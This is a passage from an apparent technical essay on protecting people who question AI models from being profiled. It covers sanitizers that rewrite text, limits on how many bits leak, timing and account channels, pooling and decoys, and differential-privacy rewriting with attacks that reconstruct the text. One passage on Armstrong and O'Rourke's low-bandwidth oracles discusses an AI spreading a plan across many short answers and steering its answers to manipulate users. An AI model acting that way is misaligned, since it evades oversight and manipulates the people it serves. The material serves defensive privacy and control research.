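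Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how often a program could still identify a text's author after an AI assistant had rewritten it. They used blog posts, work e-mails and news articles from before the era of chatbots. The main rewriter was a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, with instructions to make the text clear and professional. One program identified authors by counting short sequences of characters and words. The other was LUAR, a neural network trained to recognize authors. Each had to choose from a list of known writers:

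| Texts | Chance | Counting program, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 writers | 2% | 81.0% → 42.5% | 81.5% → 15.0% |
| E-mails, 20 writers | 5% | 93.8% → 65.1% | 71.3% → 18.8% |
| News, 25 writers | 4% | 91.0% → 81.0% | 71.0% → 70.0% |

The two programs did about equally well on the original blog posts, but after rewriting, the simpler one was right almost three times as often as LUAR. A builder who tested only with LUAR would have thought the bloggers much safer than they were. Both programs had trained only on the writers' original texts, and a profiler trained on rewritten texts would probably do better, as Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifiers did.

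Combining several messages improved identification up to a point. Among 20 bloggers, LUAR identified everyone from eight original posts, but with rewritten posts its accuracy leveled off at about 50 percent. Malik and Awan take this as evidence that collecting more messages does not recover the lost identity. But 50 percent is ten times the chance rate, so someone who sends many paraphrased questions from one account is not well hidden. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* reports a related result for AI-written text disguised as human writing, which becomes detectable again as the number of documents grows.

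The tiny Qwen model hid bloggers better than two stronger rewriters did. It reduced LUAR's accuracy on the blogs by 66.5 points, compared with 60.5 for Gemini Flash and 58.5 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging for weak sanitizers, although Qwen may have done better only because it changed more of the text.

The sanitizer's instructions also affect how well it hides the writer. In *I Am No One* (2026), plain paraphrasing lowered an authorship score only from 66.5 to 53.1, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 3-billion-parameter model lowered it to 26.0 by first profiling each author's style and then using that profile to guide the rewrite.

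In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had three much stronger models improve 300 personal stories, then tried to match each new version to its original by style alone. This succeeded for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 1.0 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, compared with 0.3 percent by chance. The last two figures don't establish near-perfect hiding, because the test used only a few simple measures, such as word length and the variety of letter sequences. The events in the stories stayed the same, so a reader could have easily matched most of them by content.

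All three models made the stories more alike in style, for example by using fewer contractions and more commas. They also used 14 percent more emotional words on average, the opposite of what a questioner who wants to hide fear needs.

Many phones and office programs now include a rewriting tool. *No Innocence in Styling* (Soumik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting styles like those in Apple Intelligence and Microsoft Copilot. The rewrites made it harder for other models to infer the writer's emotions. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (Soumik, Hasan and Shahid, 2025) found that the effect depends heavily on the chosen style. It used two sets of short texts, with 40 texts for each emotion.

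Apple's "Friendly" style hid fear best. One classifier failed to recognize fear in 55 percent of the rewritten texts from one set and 75 percent from the other. "Rewrite" lowered accuracy on fear by only about 20 percent, and "Concise" made little difference to most emotions. Shortening a frightened message evidently doesn't make it sound calm, though a builder might well pick "Concise" for a sanitizer because it sounds closest to a plain question. These classifiers had not been trained on rewritten texts either.

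### Writing the question again from notes

Regeneration should hide style better, because the program that writes the question never receives the original. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote short notes for personal texts such as wedding vows, and a model turned the notes into drafts. The researchers checked whether the writers' own style had leaked into the drafts through the notes and found no evidence that it had.

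A study of student forum posts found that much more survived. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of rewriting posts. In one, a model worked from a bullet-point summary and a template of the original. LUAR then ranked all the possible authors of each rewritten post. A post scores 1 if its true author ranks first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

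In three collections with between 5,702 and 10,626 possible authors, LUAR scored 22 to 80 times what random ranking would give, compared with 70 to 200 times for the original posts. These multiples look large because random ranking scores almost nothing among thousands of people. If every author had the same rank, 22 to 80 times chance would correspond to about 12th to 30th place. That is far from identifying the author, but it would let a profiler rule out almost everyone else.

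The template probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. It replaced the academic content with labels such as "[concept or knowledge]" but kept the student's connecting words, hedges, filler and punctuation, which a sanitizer should remove. The topics also survived rewriting. When Li and colleagues matched posts by meaning, among students with similar writing styles, rewriting barely lowered the scores because a faithful rewrite has to keep the meaning.

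Style can return if the questioner edits the result. When people in Baumler and colleagues' study revised the model's drafts, the drafts became more like their own writing. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Beating the Style Detector* and measured an average similarity of 0.498 before editing and 0.546 after, compared with 0.701 for two texts the same person wrote without help. The participants were trying to sound like themselves, so somebody who only adds a missing fact would reveal less. Still, if the sanitizer drops the operation, the questioner should restore it by ticking a box, because typing "after her op" would send some of the original wording to the profiler.

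### Where fixed forms still leak

A single open text box can undo the protection of all the other slots. A small model is likely to put "can't ring the surgery" in a box labelled "Other details". Even a box for naming a food can reveal dialect, since British people write "aubergine" and Americans "eggplant", so the sanitizer should replace both with the same code. Network normalizers have this weakness too. Handley and colleagues acknowledge that two cooperating computers on either side of a normalizer can still communicate secretly, for example through encryption.

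A rare topic can identify the person asking, however the question is worded. In the news articles that Malik and Awan tested, rewriting made almost no difference to LUAR, because each journalist covered a fixed subject. Many people take warfarin, but if only three people in a region take another drug, even a neutrally worded question about it comes from one of them or somebody close to them.

The sanitizer can't leave out the drug, but it can request the food interactions of a whole family of drugs and select the relevant part of the answer on the questioner's device. A builder can count how many people use each entry in the bank and merge the rare ones into broader entries. The answers will then be longer and less specific, and the profiler may overlook something that applies only to a rare drug.

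The sanitizer also reads the raw question to choose the form, so dialect can affect its choices, as it can when the sanitizer rewrites in a plain style. It might select "daily" for "of a morning" but "sometimes" for "in the morning". But the menus limit this leak to a number of bits that the builder can calculate.

Mistakes can depend on the questioner's dialect too. "Surgery" means a doctor's office in "can't ring the surgery", but a small model might take it for an operation and select "Recent operation: yes". That happens to be true in the grapefruit message, but a British questioner who hadn't had an operation would get advice for the wrong patient, and the false "yes" would hint at their nationality. Showing questioners the completed form before sending it would catch many of these errors, provided they can correct it only by choosing another value from the menu.

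## Limiting how much information gets through

Certifying a question form takes data on who sends which question, but a cruder limit only requires counting. If the sanitizer can send N different messages, one message can't carry more than log₂ N bits about anything, including the questioner's name, their fear or a trait that nobody has thought of. For any fact *T* about the questioner and any message *Z*,

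I(T; Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ N

H(Z) is the uncertainty about which message will arrive. The information that *T* and *Z* share can't exceed the uncertainty in either of them. Uncertainty about N possibilities is at most log₂ N bits, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. Like the data-processing inequality, these limits hold however skilled the profiler is.

The builder has to count every choice the form offers. The slot form for warfarin and grapefruit has 12 versions, which can carry at most 3.6 bits, but the drug and the food are choices too. If the menus list 100 drugs and 50 foods, the form has 60,000 possible values and can carry up to about 16 bits. A bank of 4,096 prewritten questions can carry at most 12 bits.

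### From bits to guesses

Mutual information is an average, and an average can hide a serious leak. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two programs that handle a secret number. Suppose the number has 32 bits and every value is equally likely. The first program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last five bits. The first leaks about 4.2 bits on average and the second leaks 5, so the second looks worse by that measure. But someone who sees the second program's output has only a 1 in 134 million chance of guessing the number, while the first program reveals it completely one time in eight.

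A sanitizer that hid seven questioners perfectly and forwarded the eighth one's e-mail address would look good on average in the same way. Smith therefore measures the chance that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. For a trait with values *t* and messages *z*, two lines give a limit on it:

chance of a correct guess = Σ_z max_t P(z | t) P(t)

≤ Σ_z max_t P(t) = N × base rate

The profiler's best guess for each message is the trait value that most often occurs with it, and the top line adds up how often those guesses are right. The bottom line follows because P(z | t) is never more than 1 and there are N messages. So seeing the message can multiply the profiler's chance of a correct guess by at most N.

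Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prove that a limit of this kind still holds if the profiler can choose what to guess after seeing the message, make several guesses, or count a near miss as a success. It also holds if success is measured by some other payoff that depends on how well the guess fits the questioner, such as the money from selling them a voucher. In each case, a leak of ℓ bits, by their measure, multiplies the profiler's expected success by at most 2^ℓ.

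### One person, one team and one weakness

One choice from 4,096 questions carries at most 12 of the roughly 33 bits needed to single out one of the world's eight billion people. If everyone were equally likely to have asked the question, the profiler's chance of naming the right person could rise from 1 in 8 billion to at most about 1 in 2 million. Two choices that the profiler can link to the same person carry up to 24 bits, which raises the maximum chance to about 1 in 480. Three linked choices carry up to 36 bits, more than the 33 needed, so the limit no longer rules out identifying the person with certainty.

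Usually the profiler starts with far fewer candidates. If the candidates are the roughly 70 million people in Britain, two linked questions can already give the profiler a 24 percent chance of identifying the questioner.

The limit is weak for small groups. Suppose 20 people work on a hospital ward, each equally likely to be asking, and the menu has 16 questions. The profiler has a 5 percent chance of guessing the questioner without reading anything, and the limit allows it to reach 16 × 5 = 80 percent. It would reach 80 percent if 15 of the staff each had a question that only they ever asked and the other five shared the last one, because it would always be right about the 15 and right a fifth of the time about the rest. To keep the limit at 10 percent by relying only on the size of the menu, the builder would have to cut it to two questions.

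A yes-or-no weakness is even harder to protect. Whether somebody is frightened is at most one bit, and a menu of two questions can reveal it. If half of all questioners are frightened, the limit allows the profiler to guess correctly 2 × 50 = 100 percent of the time, so cutting the menu from 4,096 questions to two guarantees no extra protection. Merging entries that separate frightened questioners from the rest can help, such as "Can she eat grapefruit?" and "Is she in danger if she eats grapefruit?"

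These figures are upper limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller. If the 20 staff chose their questions without regard to who they were, the profiler's chance would stay at 5 percent. In the earlier example with three forms of question, the limit allows a threefold improvement in guessing who works nights, but the actual shares raised the chance only from 50 to 55 percent.

Replacing the ceiling with a measured leak can require a lot of data. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows with the number of possible messages, and grows without limit as the rarest inputs get rarer. Without knowing how rare the rarest kind of questioner is, a builder can't tell when the sample is big enough.

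### Counting more than the words

N is the number of different things the profiler could observe, and the text is only part of that. The table shows how much other channels could add, using invented but plausible counts:

| What the profiler observes | Possible values | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Which question the sanitizer chose | 4,096 | 12 bits |
| Length, if longer originals produce longer messages | 16 sizes | 4 bits |
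| The hour the question arrives | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| The order of five different questions | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| A yes-or-no reply to a follow-up | 2 | 1 bit |
| The account, on a service with 4,096 users | 4,096 | 12 bits, enough to identify the questioner |
| Stored memory of earlier chats | Practically unlimited | No useful limit |

The possible values multiply and the bits add. One question together with its hour of arrival has 98,304 possible values, or 16.6 bits.

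The timing of what a user sends can reveal a lot. Issa and colleagues describe a remote-control program that sends each keystroke as the user types it. Some pairs of keys take longer to type than others, and researchers used the delays to shrink the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, or about 8 bits. A sanitizer that sends each question whole hides the rhythm of the typing but not the time of day. A single message at 4 a.m. is good evidence of night work, although identifying a person by timing usually takes many messages. According to Ellis and Lin (2026), in *Access Granted, Privacy Lost*, sparse signals such as logging in or sending a message can identify people once somebody links them over time, even if the contents are encrypted. Information leaked by timing can be counted in bits along with information leaked by the text. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds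 and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, derived limits on the leakage from such attacks, using bits that measure the chance of a correct guess.

Account data can make the sanitizer pointless. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, got ChatGPT to print the notes it received at the start of a chat. They included the name on the account, its age in weeks, the country, the phone model, the average length of Willison's messages and the local hour (6). They also summarized months of conversations, including Willison's home town and fondness for pelicans. Earlier, when asked to dress a dog as a pelican, ChatGPT had added a sign with the town's name without being asked to. If the night worker had pasted the plain warfarin question into an account like that, the model would have received their name and the hour along with it.

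Follow-up questions can narrow down who someone is quickly, even if each answer reveals at most one bit, because the profiler chooses what to ask. Smith compares two ways of finding a secret with yes-or-no tests. Trying passwords one at a time rules out one possibility per wrong guess, so 12 tries separate the possibilities into at most 13 groups. Asking each time whether the secret lies in the upper or lower half can produce 2¹², or 4,096, groups. If "Do you work nights?" and 11 follow-ups each halved the remaining candidates, the profiler could find one person among 4,096. The sanitizer should limit the total information it reveals during a conversation and refuse to answer follow-ups once it reaches that limit.

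Weak evidence about a trait also builds up across linked questions, even when the builder could certify each one as nearly harmless. In the example with three forms, one question lets the profiler guess night work correctly 55 percent of the time. If each new question from the same person is an independent draw with the same shares, 25 linked questions raise that to about 73 percent, and 100 raise it to about 89 percent.

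### Closing the other channels

Length is the easiest channel to close. The sanitizer can pad every question to the same length, though the service then has to process some extra text. Questions longer than that have to lose details or be sent in several parts, and the number of parts is also a clue. If the sanitizer picks from a bank of prewritten questions, it doesn't need padding, because the length depends only on which question it picked.

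Hiding when a question was written is more inconvenient for the user, because the sanitizer has to delay it. The sanitizer can send questions in a daily batch, say at noon, in random order, so that the profiler can't distinguish a question written at 4 a.m. from one written at 11 a.m. But someone who asks about breakfast after a night shift then has to wait until noon, so a builder might batch every hour instead and accept revealing the hour. Even daily batches reveal which days a person asks questions, which could show a shift pattern over several months. To hide that pattern, the sanitizer would have to send something every day, whether or not anyone had a question.

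To keep the profiler from linking questions, the sanitizer can open a new session for each one, with no account and no memory. Three choices from 4,096 then no longer combine into 36 bits, and each question alone gives the profiler at most a 1 in 2 million chance of identifying the questioner. The profiler also no longer has the mother's operation in its context, so the sanitizer has to send that detail again whenever it matters. In 2025 Willison could keep old conversations out of new ones by turning off ChatGPT's memory or archiving single chats, but the company could still see whose account it was.

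A questioner can avoid using their own account by going through an anonymizing proxy, a service that forwards questions under its own name and strips out details such as the internet address. The questioner then has to trust another company. The proxy also leaves the text unchanged, which may be enough to link the sessions again.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested this on real conversations. They gave an attacker three quarters of each collection with the users' identities attached, as if everyone had then switched to a proxy. The attacker compared text embeddings to find the older conversations most similar to each later one. The researchers set the threshold so that the attacker wrongly recognized at most 10 percent of users who had no history with it. At that setting, it correctly recognized at least one conversation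 for 50 to 75 percent of the known users in a collection of coding sessions, and for up to about 10 percent in WildChat, a collection of general chats. Random guessing achieved at most 5 and 1 percent, respectively.

Conversations in WildChat have a median length of 45 words, not much longer than the grapefruit message. Still, the 10 percent figure is less alarming than it looks, because if a proxy had as many unknown users as known ones, the attacker would wrongly recognize about as many unknown users as it correctly recognized known ones. A match would therefore be weak evidence. The coding result is much stronger, but it comes from only about 30 known users, and programmers return to the same projects for weeks.

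The attacker could also group anonymous conversations by author, without naming the authors, much better than chance. Two tools that rewrite text to remove identifying details and style made almost no difference to recognition. Pham and colleagues point out that their measure counts a user as recognized if any one conversation reveals who they are, so a defense has to work on every conversation. They also suspect that changing the surface style can't protect against an attacker that compares meanings. A menu would remove far more than those tools did, but it would still reveal the topics.

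### Pooling several people's questions

A group can also send its questions together. If six people each ask one question and a trusted program shuffles them into a single batch, the profiler sees the questions but not who asked each one. This works when several people could plausibly have asked the same thing, so it doesn't help the 15 ward staff whose questions only they would have asked.

Smith's example of an election shows how much a pool can hide. Suppose each of the six has a yes-or-no detail to disclose, either answer is equally likely, and the program passes on only the number of yeses. The profiler's chance of guessing all six answers is (6 + 1)/2⁶, or 11 percent. Its chance of guessing one particular person's answer is about 66 percent, compared with 50 percent without the total. In a pool of 20, the chance of guessing one person's answer drops to 59 percent. With only the total,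 the profiler can answer only questions about the group, unless it writes an answer for each case and the trusted program hands them out.

*SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for services with many users. Each person's program splits a question into a general instruction and private details, such as "Can somebody taking this drug eat this food?" and "warfarin, grapefruit". It encrypts the details so that only the model's provider can read them. An intermediary sees the instructions but not the real details. It groups people with the same instruction, mixes in decoy details and shuffles everything. The provider answers the whole list without learning who asked for what, and masks each answer so that only the person who asked can read it.

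Decoys cost money because the model has to answer them too. Mai and colleagues cut the cost by a factor of up to 5.6, compared with processing the questions separately, by sharing decoys across a group and answering identical questions only once. But the method needs enough people asking the same kind of question within a short time. It also fails if the middle party and the provider share what they know, although the researchers describe extra safeguards against that. The general instruction stays visible throughout.

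A lone questioner has no group to hide in, so their program would have to invent one. *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that hides the real question among decoys written by a small model on the user's device. If the decoys don't make sense in context, the provider can discard them and pick out the real question. The program therefore keeps the question's opening, slightly altered with random noise, and has the small model write several plausible endings. Because all the versions start the same way, the provider's computer can process the opening once and reuse the result, which limits the extra computation.

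The small model has to write decoys that a stronger one can't tell from real questions. If a decoy asks about taking a drug with breakfast, and nobody takes that drug with breakfast, a profiler that is better at pharmacology might recognize it as fake. Decoys also hide only what the person asked, not who is asking, since all the questions come from the same source. And if the real questions are repeatedly about warfarin while the decoys change topic, the profiler only needs to look for what the batches have in common. Decoys may be worth using for a private medical question, but a pool of real people is better for someone who wants to hide a weakness from a profiler.

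### Limiting the answer instead

A builder can also restrict the oracle's answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "low-bandwidth oracle" for one that can only choose from a list of safe answers. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". For longer answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. The oracle may still identify the questioner exactly, because the design leaves the question unchanged, but it has very little room to use that information. It can't write a paragraph that exploits the night worker's fear if its only choices are "yes", "no" and "ask a pharmacist first".

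Limiting an assistant to a short list of answers protects people from persuasion much better than from bad advice, because the assistant can still tailor its choice to the person. In the airline example, an assistant limited to the words "refund" and "voucher" could recommend the voucher only to customers who needed cash. It would need one bit of information about the customer and a one-bit answer.

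If the longest safe message is 5 bits, a builder could also try to get a 10-bit answer by asking two oracles for half each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two halves which are harmless alone can form a dangerous message together. They would allow splitting an answer this way only if somebody can check and reward each half before asking for the next.

For the same reason, they require that an oracle's goal be limited to the reward for its current answer, since otherwise it could spread a plan over many short answers. A reader of the online summary, *Oracle paper*, objected that this assumes the AI will cooperate. The reply was that people choose the oracle's goal, so they can define a separate reward for each answer and train the oracle on that. This is reasonable for an oracle built for the purpose, but less reassuring for a commercial model that somebody else trained. Training a model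 on single answers also doesn't guarantee that its goal will be limited to single answers.

The two kinds of limit work well together. With 12 warfarin forms and three permitted answers, a pharmacist could check the profiler's answer to every form in an afternoon. The trusted program could then store the 12 answers and give them out itself, so everyone who sends the same form would get the same advice and the profiler would never learn that the night worker asked. The stored answers would need checking again when medical advice changed, and a question that fits none of the forms would still have to go to the profiler.

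## Adding random noise with a guaranteed limit

A sanitizer can also pick its output partly at random, so that nobody who reads the output can be sure which question produced it. Differential privacy is a way to measure and limit what such an output reveals. Companies and statistical agencies mostly use it to collect data from many people. In the local version, each person's device adds the randomness before sending anything, so the person doesn't have to trust the recipient.

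A sanitizer M satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two questions x and y and any output z,

P(M(x) = z) ≤ e^ε × P(M(y) = z)

where e is about 2.718. Any output could then have come from any question, with probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means that the output reveals less. Some methods also allow a tiny probability of failure, written δ.

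The same factor limits what the profiler can learn about who is asking. For two possible questioners, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | z) / P(B | z) = [P(z | A) / P(z | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last ratio is the profiler's odds before it reads the text. The ratio before it can't exceed e^ε, even if the profiler knows exactly what A and B would each have asked. Like the limit from counting outputs, this limit holds however capable the profiler is, but it doesn't cover anything the sanitizer doesn't change, such as the account name.

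At ε = 1, one question can multiply the odds by at most 2.7. A profiler that thought A and B equally likely could become at most 73 percent sure of either one. But the ε values of linked questions add up, which is called composition. After five questions with ε = 1 each, the limit is e⁵, or about 148, and the profiler could be 99 percent sure which of the two it was. Among 4,096 equally likely users, the profiler's chance of naming the right one is at most 3.5 percent after five questions and 84 percent after ten.

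The ε values also add up across the words in a question. If a sanitizer adds noise to each word separately with ε = 1, a 50-word question has a total ε of 50. The guarantee then allows the odds that a particular person asked the question to rise by a factor of e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹. This is no protection, because singling out one of eight billion people takes a factor of only about 10¹⁰. Keeping the total at 1 would require an ε of 0.02 per word, so the sanitizer would have to choose each word almost without regard to the original.

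### Why noise suits surveys better than questions

A survey can use a lot of noise. If each person answers "Do you work nights?" truthfully with 73 percent probability and falsely otherwise, the survey satisfies ε = 1. No single answer reveals much, but across thousands of people the errors average out and the analyst can estimate the share of night workers.

A questioner needs an answer to their own question, so nothing averages out. Suppose a sanitizer chooses among N prewritten questions. The most accurate method with a given ε sends the right question with probability

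e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With the 12 warfarin forms and ε = 1, the right form goes out only 20 percent of the time. With a bank of 4,096 questions, that falls to 0.07 percent.

Sending the right one of 12 forms 90 percent of the time requires an ε of about 4.6. At that setting, one message can multiply the profiler's chance of guessing a trait by up to 10.8, compared with up to 12 for the same menu without noise. Noise weak enough to leave the question usable therefore adds little protection to a small menu.

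### Replacing words with similar words

The oldest of the main methods for text works on one word at a time. The sanitizer looks up the word's embedding, adds random noise to it, and sends the word whose embedding is closest to the result. Other versions draw a replacement from a list, giving similar words a higher probability.

Most of these systems use a weaker guarantee, metric differential privacy, in which the allowed factor is e^(ε × d) and d is the distance between the two words' embeddings. At ε = 1, the allowed factor for two words 6 units apart is 403. The profiler may struggle to tell "warfarin" from another blood thinner but still easily recognize that the word was a drug.

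Replacing words this way leaves the text recognizable but introduces errors. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) shows a restaurant review after such a program had processed it with ε = 8 per word. The program changed the price of a cocktail from 8 dollars to 9 and turned a seared tuna appetizer into a seared tuna dessert. A similar mistake in the name of a drug could be dangerous. The new text also has exactly as many words as the original, which reveals the original's length.

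Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, measured how well word replacement hides authors. They used 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten people, with an average of about 209 words, and trained a classifier to name the reviewer. On the original reviews it was right 95 percent of the time. The table shows its accuracy after one of the replacement methods, called CMP. In the last column, GPT-4o mini had also tried to restore the original text from the noised version:

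| ε per word | Similarity in meaning to the original | Trained on original reviews | Trained on noised reviews | Trained on restored reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 20.2% | 73.5% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 34.1% | 76.0% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 55.9% | 84.0% | 76.5% |

At ε = 1, the classifier trained on original reviews did little better at identifying authors than always naming the most frequent reviewer, which would be right about 17 percent of the time. But a classifier trained on noised reviews was still right 73.5 percent of the time, although the text had lost nearly all its meaning. A separate program that judged whether the noised reviews were positive did no better than calling all of them positive.

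A sanitizer can preserve more of a text by adding noise to fewer words. *DP-IPI* (2026) does this for clinical notes, replacing only details that a detector flags as indirect identifiers. The resulting notes were about as useful for medical prediction tasks as notes without the noise, and significantly more useful than notes processed in full by either of two older methods. But like other detect-and-edit sanitizers, it can miss cues.

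### Noise inside the rewriting model

DP-BART, which Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023), in *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy*, introduced, protects the whole text at once. BART is a language model with two halves. An encoder turns a text into a long list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into text. DP-BART works between them:

1. The encoder converts the question into numbers.
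2. The program clips every number to a fixed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, which limits how much any two questions can differ.
3. It adds random noise in proportion to that limit.
4. The decoder writes a new text from the noisy numbers.

The noise grows with 2C√n, where C is the clipping limit and n is how many numbers there are. Even a 20-token text (a token is a word or part of one) produces 15,360 numbers. Igamberdiev and Habernal halved the noise by setting about three quarters of these numbers to zero and retraining the model to work without them. They also trained the best version, DP-BART-PR+, to decode noisy numbers.

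They limited texts to 20 tokens to keep the noise down. The grapefruit message would lose its second half, including the question.

The guarantee covers the entire text, but the experiments used ε values from 10 to 2,500. One product review read, "It slows the game performance a bit, but it's totally worth it!" At ε = 2,500, the output of DP-BART-PR+ kept the meaning and described the game's performance as "a bit sluggish". At ε = 1,000, the output included the phrase "that time of year again", and at ε = 250 it repeated the word "morning". At the lowest values, most outputs were empty.

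Igamberdiev and Habernal call the guarantee at ε = 250 very weak, since e²⁵⁰ is a number with 109 digits, and note that other applications of differential privacy use values between about 0.01 and 10. A person could keep the total ε from growing with each text by combining all their texts and rewriting them together under one ε, but someone who needs an answer today can't wait until they have written all their later questions.

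*Look Twice before You Leap* more recently tested DP-BART-PR+ at ε = 2,500, using the same synthetic conversations and DeepSeek profiler as for its own editing loop. The profiler's accuracy fell from 44.4 to 26.5 percent, but the rewritten texts scored only 2.7 out of 10 for meaning, and 98 percent of them contained invented content. The editing loop hid traits better and kept more of the meaning, but it has no formal guarantee.

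A mathematical error can also void a guarantee. *DP-Rewrite* (2022) reports that ADePT, an earlier system of this kind, did not meet its stated guarantee because a miscalculation made it add too little noise. The correct amount is √n times larger, where n is the number of values that receive noise. Igamberdiev and Habernal's version of ADePT has 1,024 such values, so it needs 32 times as much noise.

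### Sampling a paraphrase at high temperature

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score and then drawing one at random, with higher scores more likely. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the top token, and at a high one it often picks others. Utpala and colleagues' DP-Prompt asks a model to paraphrase a text at high temperature and treats this ordinary randomness as the noise. If all scores lie between b₁ and b₂, the temperature is T and the paraphrase has n tokens, then

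ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁) / T

The guarantee covers the whole paraphrase but weakens with every token, so *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) describes it as a guarantee for single words. The paper tests DP-Prompt with ε set to 137 and 206. If those values apply to each word, 50 words at ε = 137 give a total ε of 6,850.

If the scores span 10 points, a 50-token paraphrase at a temperature of 1.5 has an ε of about 667. Lowering ε to 1 would require a temperature of 1,000. At that temperature, the highest-scoring token is only 1 percent more likely than the lowest-scoring one, so the output would be a string of random tokens.

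At moderate temperatures, DP-Prompt preserved text much better than the older methods. With GPT-3.5 paraphrasing at a temperature of 1.5, a program could tell positive Yelp and film reviews from negative ones as well as it could before paraphrasing. The attacker's score for identifying which of ten reviewers wrote a review fell by 73 percent on Yelp and 54 percent on the film reviews, but by only 24 and 10 percent when the attacker trained on paraphrased reviews. Utpala and colleagues ran their main experiments without clipping the model's token scores, partly because OpenAI didn't expose them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can only store scores within some range, but that range could make ε enormous.

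The researchers acknowledge that using GPT-3.5 defeats the purpose, because it sent the raw reviews to OpenAI. They also tried six open models with up to 7 billion parameters, but none preserved the reviews' sentiment as well as GPT-3.5, even at half its temperature. With this method, a weaker sanitizer can give the same formal guarantee as a stronger one, but its paraphrases are less useful.

A common software setting can cancel the guarantee without warning. Many programs restrict a model to the 40 or so highest-scoring tokens because this makes the text read better. Some outputs then become impossible for some inputs, so no finite ε applies. With one 7-billion-parameter model at a high temperature, this setting raised the attacker's score for naming film reviewers from 0.05 to 0.27.

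Newer work shows that ε is a poor guide to the text a system produces. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) ran six systems on a short comment whose writer had used something once, found that it helped, and asked readers in capital letters not to share their name. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the comment almost word for word but in lowercase, while DP-BART returned an unrelated line inviting people to share a story. At ε = 10, DP-Prompt produced gibberish and DP-BART produced nothing.

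Noise also changes the tone of the rewritten text. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) compared a noisy paraphraser with a system that replaces words to suit their context, and found that both made text less interactive and less persuasive. This might help a questioner who wants to sound less frightened, but the paper studied style in general, so it doesn't show that signs of fear disappear.

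### Recovering the original words

If the guarantee holds for any reader, it may seem odd that attackers can undo the noise. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best possible way to do it for word replacement. For each word in the noised text, the attacker considers every original word that could have produced it and multiplies three things together:

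1. how often the sanitizer turns that original into the word the attacker sees;
2. how common the original is in similar texts;
3. how well the original fits the noised words around it.

The attacker picks the word with the highest result. If the method is public, so is the first number. The attacker can estimate the other two from similar text. Tong and colleagues did this with 1,000 sentences and BERT, a small language model from 2018. They recovered about half of the words that a method called CusText+, with ε = 4, had treated as sensitive in a set of film reviews. They estimated that an attacker with perfect knowledge of the probabilities would recover only about 52 percent, so a much stronger model would have recovered few additional words.

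This doesn't contradict the theorem, because e⁴ is about 55. If a word could have been any of 20 equally likely words, a guarantee with ε = 4 allows the attacker to be right up to 74 percent of the time. The guarantee for one word also doesn't cover clues in the others. In "My mum's just gone on ___ after her op", the surrounding words make a drug likely. Noise on those words removes some of this evidence, but the attacker can combine what is left. The limit for the whole text accounts for this combined evidence, but over many words it becomes far too weak to rule anything out.

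Meisenbacher and colleagues used larger language models for the same task. An attacker who knows the method can add noise to some texts of its own, show a model three of them with their originals, and ask it to restore others. The researchers tested this on e-mails by 28 employees of Enron, an energy company. A classifier identified the sender of the original e-mails 38 percent of the time. Adding noise with a method called 1-Diffractor, at ε = 0.1 per word, reduced its accuracy to 8.7 percent. Restoring the noised e-mails with GPT-4o mini raised it to 29.2 percent. A classifier trained on noised e-mails reached 26.6 percent without any restoration, so the language model mainly made up for the first classifier's lack of training on noised text.

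But restoration can also help the questioner. In the Yelp table, the classifier trained on restored reviews did worse than the one trained on noised reviews, probably because GPT-4o mini had smoothed away some of the differences between reviewers. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that the sanitizer restore the text itself before sending it. The profiler would then receive only the restored text, whereas an attacker that has the noised text can skip the restoration. This extra step can't weaken the formal guarantee as long as the restoring model never sees the original.

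This smoothing is risky for questions because, at strict settings, the language model tended to build on the wrong words that the noise had introduced. At ε = 1, the restored Yelp reviews had a similarity of only 0.24 to the originals. Smoothing could turn a visibly garbled question about warfarin into a fluent question about the wrong drug, which would get a confident answer. The sanitizer would have to check the drug against the original question before showing that answer.

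### Measured leakage and the formal ceiling

People who build these systems reply that the formal ε describes the worst case over any two texts, and that real leakage can be far lower. Li and colleagues make this case with an audit that gives an attacker one noised text and a list of possible originals and asks which one it came from. In one version a language model compares the wording, and in the other the attacker compares embeddings. Systems with similar formal guarantees differed greatly in how often the attacker chose correctly, so measured leakage is a fairer way to compare them.

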